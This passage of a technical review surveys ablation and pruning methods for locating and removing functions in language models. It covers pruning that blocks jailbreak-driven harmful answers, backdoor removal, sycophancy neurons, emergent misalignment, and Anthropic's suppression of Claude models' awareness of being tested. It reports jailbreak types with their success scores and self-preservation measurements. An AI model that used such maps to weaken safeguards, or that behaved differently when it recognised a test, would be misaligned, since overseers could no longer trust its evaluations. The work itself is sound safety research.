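| Resample | its value on another, randomly chosen text | 4, or sometimes 0 | another text's value won't confuse later layers |
| Peak | its most common value | 4 | it has one clear resting value |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest loss | found by search | there is time to search for each component |

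Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component was carrying about the text. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which leads later layers to treat the text as a different one, or puts them in a state that never arose in training. They argue that only deletion measures importance. Optimal ablation therefore uses the constant $a^*$ that does the least harm:

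$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,L(M_A(x,a), M(x))$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, and $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$. Zero and mean ablation each fix $A$ at a particular constant, so neither can do less harm than optimal ablation, which uses the best constant. Resampling can't either, because its expected loss is an average over many constants. None of these replacements contains information about the current text, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

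Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, roughly nine tenths of the harm from setting it to zero came from spoofing, not from losing the information it carried.

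The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a good reference for this task because the sentences match almost word for word. Counterfactual ablation is less useful for mapping broad abilities because it is much harder to write a matching text without, for example, "coding ability" in it.

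Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation after noticing that most attention neurons have a resting value, usually near zero, and depart from it when they respond to something. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral-7B, its next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean and 48.0% with zero. With resampling it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%, but they took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text, which is harsher than Li and Janson's resampling from the same task. The ranking varied by model. With 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, zero ablation did better than peak, and in an image classifier the differences between zero, mean and peak were too small to matter.

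Zero ablation has one clear advantage for an engineer who plans to delete a neuron, because it measures what deletion will do. The engineer could also delete the neuron and add the constant vector $a^* v_j$ to the layer's output. This makes optimal ablation permanent and takes almost no computation when the network runs. The same method works for mean and peak ablation.

### Dissociation and controls

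Ablating a component might harm performance on every task, so a rise in the loss on code doesn't show that the component is specialized for code. The researcher also needs to test a second task, such as prose. If ablation harms performance on code but not on prose, the result is a single dissociation. This suggests specialization, but performance on code might just be more fragile, so that almost any damage to the network affects it first.

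A double dissociation rules out the explanation that code is more fragile than prose. The researcher finds one component whose removal harms code and spares prose, and a second whose removal harms prose and spares code. Fragility can't explain both results, since code would have to be both more and less fragile than prose. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning with patients who have damage to different parts of the brain. The two functions may still share other components, so a double dissociation shows that they are partly separate but not how separate they are.

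Han and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their ablations did about ten times as much harm within a domain as outside it. That figure is an average, so it doesn't establish a double dissociation for every pair of domains.

Removing any large set of components does some harm, so the researcher should also ablate random sets of the same size, preferably of the same type and from the same layers. In their study of theory of mind, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that most of the damage did not depend on which units they removed. Michaud and colleagues pruned neurons from Llama-3.2-1B to make a model for Python. After a moderate amount of recovery training, the model did equally well whether they had removed the neurons with the lowest attribution scores or random ones. They conclude that the model's neurons don't seem to divide into Python and non-Python groups, at least not groups that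 attribution can find. But the retraining may have erased a difference that existed just after pruning.

The researcher should choose components using one set of texts and measure their effect on another. Suppose none of 10,000 components has any effect, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will still be about 0.04 by chance, and the same component will score around zero on new texts.

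Justifying a broad label takes more than new examples of the same task. If every test text is a Python exercise, a component that handles indentation could be mistaken for one that handles programming. Testing on a language with no indentation rules would expose the mistake. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare research methods for brains and networks, argue that linking parts to behaviour requires breaking down the behaviour as carefully as the network. For example, they would ask for a formal definition of lying by an AI system before asking whether the intention to deceive is localised.

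### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer has a model with five components, A to E, and measures how much the loss rises on code and on prose after each ablation.

| Ablated | Rise in loss on code | Rise in loss on prose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| C and D together | 0.38 | 0.03 |

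A is specific to code and E to prose, and together they form a double dissociation. B is shared. C and D look idle when the engineer ablates them one at a time, but removing both does almost as much harm to code as removing A. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is their interaction:

$J_{CD} = 0.38 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.36$

C and D are redundant. Either can do the job alone, so each single ablation leaves a backup running.

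Suppose the engineer wants to remove coding and keep prose. Based on the single ablations, they would remove only A and leave C and D active. Removing A, C and D would be better. If the effect of A adds to the joint effect of C and D, this raises the loss by 0.78 on code and 0.05 on prose. This estimate relies on another untested assumption about interactions, so the engineer should ablate all three together before relying on it.

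The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so the rise of 0.05 on prose multiplies the typical probability by $e^{-0.05} \approx 0.95$, a drop of about 5%. For code the factor is $e^{-0.78} \approx 0.46$, which is serious damage but does not erase the ability. Removing B as well would raise the loss by another 0.30 on code and 0.28 on prose, which is worthwhile only if the code is dangerous enough to justify the added damage to prose.

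The backup pair causes a worse mistake when shrinking the model into a coding assistant. Judging by the single ablations, C, D and E could all be deleted, worsening code performance by only 0.04 in total. Deleting all three would actually worsen it by about 0.40, ten times the estimate and as much as deleting A. Deleting E and only one of the pair should worsen it by about 0.03.

### The same error in a system with known parts

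Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, measured this error in an artificial network whose 24 components had roles fixed in advance. Three components were critical. Three pairs were redundant, so either member was enough, and three pairs were complementary, so both members had to work. The rest were two replaceable parts (each with a standby duplicate), three weak parts and two that did nothing. The paper measured harm as the average squared change in the network's output probability, divided by the normal variance of that output.

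Adding up the harm from single ablations underestimates the harm of removing a redundant pair and overestimates the harm of removing a complementary one. For example, if two parts only work together and removing either causes a harm of 0.3, removing both also causes a harm of 0.3, but the sum is 0.6, so the interaction $J$ is $-0.3$. A map made from single ablations can leave out redundant parts altogether, though it will still show that complementary parts matter.

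Every serious method found the critical parts without error, including a simple ranking by the size of the weights. Predicting the effect of removing two parts at once was harder. Adding the effects of removing each part alone gave an average error of only 0.004 overall, because most pairs didn't interact. On a test set of pairs chosen because they did interact, the error was 0.054.

Tomaszewski also trained a program to predict the harm from removing a pair of parts, using all 24 single ablations, 56 of the 276 possible pairs and a few substitutions. It predicted the correct sign of the interaction for 58 of 60 redundant pairs but only 18.3% of complementary pairs, and the experiment doesn't show why. On ordinary pairs, it was much less accurate than adding the harms from removing each part alone.

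A further experiment turned the predictions into decisions. Given six candidate pairs, each method had to pick the one whose removal would do the least harm. Tomaszewski scored the choice from 0 for the best pair to 1 for the worst:

| Type of decision | Adding single ablations | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs matter | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Complementary pairs matter | 0.52 | 0.56 |

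An engineer could use addition by default and test the pairs that seem likely to back each other up, but those pairs are hard to find. Tomaszewski tried favouring pairs with similar connections, correlated activity and large single effects, but this worked no better than testing pairs at random. Testing more pairs did help. In a version of the experiment without substitutions, the average error fell from 0.034 with 4 tested pairs to 0.015 with 56.

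A real model has too many combinations of parts to test them all. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The feed-forward neurons of Mistral-7B form about 105 billion pairs. The artificial network is also an easy case, because its backups come in pairs. If three components could each do a job alone, testing every pair would miss them.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

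Researchers have found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. When it completes the sentence about Mary and John, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Other heads, called backup name movers, have a significant effect only after researchers ablate the name movers, which is a form of self-repair. Researchers found the backups by ablating combinations of heads, guided by a guess about what the heads did.

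*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains why the standard test misses such heads. The test uses two texts, an original and an altered version with a different right answer, and can be run in two ways. Noising runs the model on the original text but gives one component its value from the altered text. Denoising runs the model on the altered text but restores one component to its original value. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, describes noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

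When either of two components is enough to give the right answer, noising just one has no effect because the other still works, so noising misses them. Denoising starts with both corrupted and detects them, because restoring either one recovers the answer. When the answer needs both components, noising either one ruins it, but restoring just one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses them.

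Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising score equals the denoising score plus an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For the backup name movers, this term is negative, which lowers their noising scores. In the same model, denoising misses heads that detect repeated words or look at the previous word, scoring them near zero because they matter only when other heads are active too.

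A large gap between the two scores therefore suggests that a component has backups or partners. Measuring the gap takes two tests per component rather than a search through combinations. How closely the scores agree depends on the texts. Their rankings of GPT-2 small's heads were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) when the altered text only changed a word from singular to plural. The correlation was 0.15 on the task with names in GPT-2 medium, where the two texts differed more.

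Interactions between parts can also make removing more of them less harmful than removing fewer. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced its preference for the right name by less than ablating only the 26 heads that researchers had identified as responsible for the task.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods of localisation on the same models and tasks. The tasks were the one with names, one- and two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The four models had up to 8 billion weights. Each method had to produce a circuit, a set of components and connections that can perform the task while everything else is ablated. The benchmark scores a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness:

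$f = \dfrac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$

Here $m$ is the preference for the right answer, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that $m$ is the same for the circuit as for the full model. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and averaged the distance from 1, so lower scores are better. They kept some test data private, including names that don't occur in the public data, to stop researchers from tuning a method to the test.

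The best method overall was a version of attribution that scores connections and uses integrated gradients with five steps. Its distance was 0.01 to 0.04 on the task with names and 0.22 on the harder science questions, compared with roughly 0.7 for random circuits. Scoring whole components instead of connections did much worse. Mueller and colleagues explain this by circuit size, since when a circuit includes a component, the benchmark counts all of that component's outgoing connections.

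A faithful circuit may still be the wrong one, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a circuit they had specified. They then measured how often each method ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. Another version of attribution with integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.81. The method that was best overall scored 0.71. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, scored 0.28, below the random control's 0.44. They suggest that exact patching's results were uneven because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

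The best kind of ablation also differed between faithfulness and correctness. Circuits found with counterfactual ablation were more faithful than those found with mean or optimal ablation, but the faithfulness test used counterfactual ablation too. On the model with the known circuit, basic attribution scored lower for correctness with counterfactual ablation (0.73) than with mean (0.78) or optimal ablation (0.77). The differences are small and come from a single model, but they are a reason not to judge a method by a test that uses the same kind of ablation.

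A second part of the benchmark tested methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the digit to carry in addition. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better for this than ordinary neurons. Sun and colleagues, however, had found that features did better than neurons when they used written descriptions of groups of features to predict activity. Features may be easier than neurons to describe in words but no better as places to intervene.

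*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, though the gains over the best earlier results were often small. Another team noticed that some connections scored positive on one sample of the data and negative on another, so they recomputed the scores on many random resamples and dropped the connections whose sign kept changing. Their method matched or beat the earlier ones on several tasks, but it did worse for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, with a distance of 0.45 against 0.09 for basic attribution. The competition shows progress in finding faithful circuits, but Arad and colleagues give no scores for the new methods on the model with the known circuit, so it is unclear whether these methods are better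 at finding the right components.

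## Disabling parts that produce unwanted outputs

An engineer who knows which components matter for an unwanted function can remove them from a trained model. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a forget set and a retain set. The retain set should include material close to the target, where accidental damage is most likely.
2. Score each component by its importance to the forget set relative to the retain set.
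3. Remove the few components with the highest scores.
4. Measure performance on new examples of both kinds.
5. Score the remaining components again and repeat, stopping when the damage to wanted abilities reaches a limit fixed in advance.

The repeated scoring helps to catch backup parts that take over once the main one is gone.

### Selective pruning of coding ability

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, named this procedure selective pruning and used it to remove coding ability. They scored neurons by activity, which is much cheaper than ablating each one. For a neuron with activation $z(d)$ on input $d$, and a dataset $D$ of $N$ inputs, they tried four measures of importance:

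- $I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{d \in D : z(d) > 0\}$, how often the neuron is active
- $I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_d |z(d)|$, its average distance from zero
- $I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_d z(d)^2}$, which gives more weight to large activations
- $I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_d (z(d) - \bar z)^2}$, how much its activation varies

A neuron whose activation is always 4 has an $I_{\text{abs}}$ of 4 but an $I_{\text{std}}$ of 0, because a constant carries no information about the text. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly used $I_{\text{abs}}$, which performed well most reliably. They then ranked the neurons by a ratio:

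$\text{Score}(n) = \dfrac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A neuron that averages 2 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 18. A neuron that averages 8 on code and 4 on other text scores only about 2, so it is disabled later even though it is more active on code. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps nearly silent neurons from ranking too high. Without it, a neuron that averages 0.001 on code and 0.00001 on other text would score 100.

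The researchers tested four families of language model with up to 6.9 billion weights. Their forget set was code from GitHub, and their retain set was the Pile, a broad collection of text, with most of the code filtered out. They deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons in each of 50 rounds, until none remained.

In Meta's largest OPT model, pruning that cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on other text by about 20%. When pruning stopped at a 5% loss of accuracy on other text, accuracy on code had fallen by only about 35%. By the time perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, had doubled on other text, it had risen 64-fold on code. This means the loss rose by about 4.2 on code and 0.7 on other text. The pruning was clearly selective, but a model that loses a fifth of its accuracy on ordinary text is badly damaged.

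These figures measure how well the model predicts the next token, which is an indirect test of programming ability. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether they removed knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text formatted like code.

An earlier forum report on the same approach summarised each experiment as a percentage called separability. Its author plotted accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other as pruning went on, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 means that the two abilities declined together, while 0 or 2 means perfect separation, so separability is $100 \times |1 - \text{area}|$. For code against other text, it was roughly 65–75% in the larger models and 45–65% in the smaller ones. For Python against other code, it was only 20–35% and 0–20%, respectively. The author called the measure flawed, and a score of 75% doesn't mean that three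 quarters of the coding neurons are used only for coding.

The forum report also concluded that attention heads are more general and feed-forward layers more specific to a task. Pochinkov and Schoots later compared the two by finding, for each model, the largest gap between the percentage drop in accuracy on code and the drop on other text:

| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
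|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa, 355 million | 58.3 | 41.5 |

The conclusion holds for three of the four models. The exception, Pythia, is also the only one trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected it to make abilities harder to separate because it encourages redundancy. The models differ in other ways too, so testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout.

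Selective pruning needs a dataset that captures the unwanted ability. To remove coding ability, a developer can easily collect code, but to remove the ability to manipulate people, they must first find texts that draw on that ability and little else.

### Removing harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied individual weights, which are much smaller units than neurons. They asked which weights a model needs to comply with a harmful request after a jailbreak has got past its refusals. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

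They scored each weight with a signed version of the attribution method:

$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left[W_{ij}\,\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$

Here $L$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful response, given the request. Setting the weight to zero changes $L$ by about $-I$. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is $-0.2$, then $I = 0.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.1$, so removing the weight should raise $L$ by about 0.1, which makes the harmful response less likely. Orgad and colleagues considered removing only weights with negative scores.

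They computed the scores on 412 harmful requests, with answers from a jailbroken copy of the same model. They also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, so as to protect any weight with a large effect in either direction. If $S^{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers and $S^{\text{benign}}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ for ordinary ones, they removed the weights in the first set that were not in the second:

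$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{benign}}(p)$

With Pochinkov and Schoots's ratio, a neuron that matters for ordinary text can still be removed if it matters enough for the forget set, but here no weight in the protected set is removed. The researchers chose $p$ and $q$ on separate validation data. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

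They then tested the pruned models with eight kinds of jailbreak. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and whether the answer contained specific, relevant help. The table gives average scores before and after pruning for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play instruction, over ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
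| 256 invented exchanges before the request | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The improvement was large in most cases, but Llama remained vulnerable to long prompts full of invented exchanges, and the larger Qwen model kept about two thirds of its harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning. A harder test disabled the models' refusals and supplied the opening of a harmful answer. On validation data, pruning still reduced harmfulness by 82% to 95% and lowered scores on trivia questions by no more than five percentage points. The pruned models, unable to refuse, often produced repetitive nonsense.

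Two controls suggest that these particular weights matter. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmfulness, but by less. Pruning weights chosen from one type of harm also reduced others. For example, pruning for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. The method did not work for factual knowledge, because removing it also reduced harmfulness roughly in proportion. This suggests that facts depend on weights with many uses.

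The pruned models kept most of their general ability on most benchmarks, with the largest loss in following instructions. However, benchmarks can miss damage to neighbouring subjects. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about financial advice, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards, which could make it useless to a bank. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but began with an apology in 73.0% and 45.9% of cases.

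The harmful weights were easier to separate in models that had undergone safety training. When the models were given the opening of an answer and pruning could lower trivia scores by at most five points, it reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the safety-trained Llama but by 47.5% in the version without that training. A similar difference appeared between two training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints. With refusals disabled and a limit of ten points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and by 94.1% after the next stage, where it learned to prefer better answers to worse ones.

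Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training concentrates harmful generation in fewer, more separable weights, though they acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could distinguish its effect from that of any additional training. If they are right, modules useful for safety need not form during the original training on text. Separation also improved with size across four Qwen models, with none at 1.5 billion weights and the clearest at 14 and 32 billion. All four are small by current standards, and the researchers describe their results as insight into models rather than a defence ready for use. The maps could also be misused to weaken a model's safeguards.

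### Producing harm and recognising it

Casper's readers had worried that removing a tendency might also remove the ability to recognise it. Orgad and colleagues tested this for harmful content by separately measuring the ability to produce a harmful answer, refuse a request, explain why a request is harmful, and classify a request as harmful or not.

Pruning the weights for producing harmful answers left the other three abilities largely intact. But the pruned models at first refused to explain or classify harmful requests. These abilities reappeared only when the researchers supplied the first words of an answer, so a content moderator would have trouble using such a model without a similar workaround.

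The researchers could impair a model's ability to produce harmful output without impairing its ability to refuse, and vice versa, which is called a double dissociation. Other separations depended on the model. They could remove classification from the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and spare its other abilities, but trying this in Llama also damaged trivia accuracy and coherence.

The removed weights were necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. Keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest destroys the model, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and other general abilities. Pruning also did not erase the knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some had the right structure but no usable content.

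This result is encouraging for efforts to disable dishonesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty can be separated in the same way. Harmful requests have recognisable subjects, and developers had already trained these models extensively to treat them differently from other requests.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice may, for example, start giving harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with medicine. Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing weights before the fine-tuning. They used three datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. For each one they:

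1. fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples;
2. had that copy answer 1,000 further prompts;
3. used the answers to score the weights, and removed the selected weights from the original model;
4. fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning. Pruning reduced the rate of emergent misalignment in every model and dataset tested, and the pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. Pruning weights chosen with one dataset often also reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on another. Removing random weights didn't help, and neither did removing the weights for harmful answers, so emergent misalignment and harmful answers seem to depend on different parts of the network.

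The experiment resembles Ngo's speculative suggestion of deliberately training in some misbehaviour to cut it out. Here the misbehaviour existed only in a disposable copy, which the researchers used to decide what to remove from the original. A developer would still need to guess what kind of bad data might cause the problem, but the transfer between datasets means the guess need not be exact.

### Removing backdoors without a forget set

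A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker might train a road-sign classifier to label any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so has no forget set.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used only a retain set of clean inputs. They removed the neurons with the lowest average activity on these inputs, reasoning that such neurons might respond only to a backdoor's trigger. An attacker who expects this can place the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also activate, so they then fine-tuned the network on clean data, which can overwrite a backdoor in those neurons. Fine-tuning alone is less reliable because neurons that are inactive on clean data receive almost no updates.

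Researchers still use fine-pruning as a baseline when they test new defences. It works less well against later attacks, which make triggered inputs produce nearly normal activity and so leave fewer idle neurons to find. It is also harder to use on language models, because a neuron that is inactive on a modest clean dataset may be needed for a rare language or an obscure subject.

### Twenty neurons and sycophancy

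Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons behind sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 147,000 feed-forward neurons. The three work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. They scored each neuron by a product:

$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n$

The first factor, $c_n$, measures how strongly the neuron's output favours "No" over "Yes" as the first word of the answer. The second, $\Delta a_n$, is the change in the neuron's activation when a false claim replaces a true one in the prompt. A neuron scores highly only if it reacts to the false claim and can also influence the first word.

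In the main test, the model answered a factual question correctly, then the user objected and proposed a wrong answer. The intact model gave in on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%). With 20 neurons ablated, it gave in on none, though with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Ablation also had a serious drawback, because the model stopped correcting users' misconceptions. On 200 prompts that contained a common misconception, the intact model corrected the user 51.5% of the time, but with 10 of these neurons ablated, it never did. Asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the ablated model first agreed, then said that the capital is Paris. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever was said before, so it abandons its own correct answers but also challenges the user's false claims. "Sycophancy neurons" would therefore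 be the wrong label, but an engineer who tested only whether the model abandons correct answers would not have noticed.

Doubling the neurons' output worked better for correcting false claims, raising the rate from 52% to 88%. Liu and colleagues don't report whether doubling also made the model give in more often when challenged, as their explanation predicts. Multiplying the output by five made the text less coherent.

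The circuit was less concentrated in Qwen3-4B, where ablating 50 neurons reduced the rate of giving in from 60% to 16.7%. The researchers also looked for neurons for seven other behaviours in this model. For six of them, including code generation and recalling facts, ablating the 50 highest-scoring neurons had no effect. They suggest that a few neurons control a behaviour only where later training opposes a tendency from the original training, which fits Orgad and colleagues' finding about safety training. But their method measures only the choice of the first word, so it could easily miss neurons that matter later in a piece of code.

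### Reversing weights instead of zeroing them

An engineer can multiply a component's output by $-1$ instead of zeroing it, so that the component counteracts the behaviour it once supported. Liu and colleagues call this inversion.

According to the attribution estimate, reversing a weight's sign has twice the effect of zeroing it, but also does twice the damage to any wanted function that uses the weight. The estimate becomes less reliable as the change grows. In the earlier example of $L = (w-1)^2$ with $w = 1$, zeroing the weight raises the loss to 1 and reversing it raises the loss to 4.

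Task arithmetic, a method that Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, reverses a change in the weights instead of the weights themselves. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour and subtracts the resulting change from the original:

$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta)$

This method needs no map because it adjusts every weight that fine-tuning changed. But it requires making a model that behaves worse, and Pochinkov and Schoots note that this could help someone who wants such a model.

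Pochinkov and Schoots compared task arithmetic with selective pruning at removing toxic comments from GPT-2 Large. Task arithmetic reduced the toxic share of generated comments from 4.8% to 0.8%. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons reduced it from 3.5% to 0.3%. Both methods raised perplexity on ordinary text by 0.5. The starting figures differ because Pochinkov and Schoots took the task arithmetic result from the earlier paper and measured the pruning result themselves. Each percentage comes from 1,000 comments, so about eight comments were still toxic after task arithmetic and three after pruning. That difference is too small to show which method works better.

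### Temporary suppression as a test

Temporarily disabling something can also show how a model would behave without it. Anthropic did this in its 2025 test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described above, by suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested (its "evaluation awareness").

This is a form of steering, so it acts on a direction in activation space rather than on physical parts. The many components that write to that direction keep running, and the effect ends when the researchers stop subtracting. Subtraction can also overshoot. If the model's activations read 3 along the direction and the researchers subtract 5, the result is $-2$, which may amount to a strong signal that the situation is real rather than no signal.

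*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations over its later training, and that Anthropic took some of its directions from sparse autoencoder features.

Anthropic repeated the test on later models, generally with small effects:

- For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, suppression led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to a passage quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*.
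- For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.
- For Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered it modest.

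In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that mentions of being tested were significantly more common than in earlier models, and that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic judged that this awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

A small effect is reassuring only if the suppression worked. It may fail because the model recognises tests in ways the chosen direction doesn't capture, or because self-repair restores the information in later layers. Outside researchers can study the method on open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six such models, with 7 to 49 billion weights, and also compares versions of Olmo 3 from successive stages of training.

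A large effect can mislead too, because any strong disturbance may change behaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise self-preservation scores in either of the two models tested. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the score fell from 33.2% to 22.4% when the researchers steered against evaluation awareness, and to 27.0% when they steered towards it. Both directions lowered the score, so at least part of the change probably comes from the disturbance itself. The model's results also varied a lot between runs, so a comparison with random directions of the same size would help.

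The direction may also represent something other than its label. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. A model may notice tests partly because it is trying to work out what the person wants. If so, suppressing its awareness of tests could also change how eager it is to please.

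## Keeping only the parts a narrow task needs

An engineer can also list what a model must still be able to do, then use a functional map to remove everything else. This is the whitelist in Casper's scoping agenda. It needs a retain set that covers the task but no forget set, so it can remove dangerous skills that no evaluator has tested for, provided the task doesn't use the same components.

Michaud and colleagues give further safety reasons for wanting narrow models. Such models may be easier to understand and verify. Relying on them might also reduce the chance that people lose control of AI, because a system needs a wide range of skills to act on its own in the world.

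Pruning protects least against misuse that resembles the model's intended task. A coding assistant has to keep the components for writing code, which could also be used to write malware. The engineer also risks losing any ability the retain set leaves out. If the set contains only ordinary Python files, pruning may remove the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, or to handle a file format that a customer needs once a year. A company with twenty tasks would also need twenty pruned models instead of one general model.

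### Learning a narrow skill from broad data

A developer could train a narrow model on narrow data without any map. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, compositional multitask sparse parity, to show when this can fail. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few are control bits, each with its own small set of task bits later in the string. When one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its task bits, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. When several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all their task bits together. The input doesn't indicate which task bits belong to which control bit.

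Suppose control bit A has the task bits 1, 0, 1 and control bit B has 1, 0, 0. The answer is 0 with only A on and 1 with only B on. With both on, the six bits contain three ones, so the answer is 1. A network that has already computed the separate parities, 0 and 1, can take their parity to get the joint answer.

The main experiment used four control bits, each with four task bits hidden among 64. The composite task, with all four control bits on, depends on all 16 of these task bits. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, and a network that uses only 15 of the right ones still does no better than chance, so getting close provides no training signal. Each single task depends on only four bits, which can be chosen in 635,376 ways.

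Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on the four single tasks and the composite task together. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it, even though every example was now composite. This is probably because the first layer learns the four small parities and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task less reliably, in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly.

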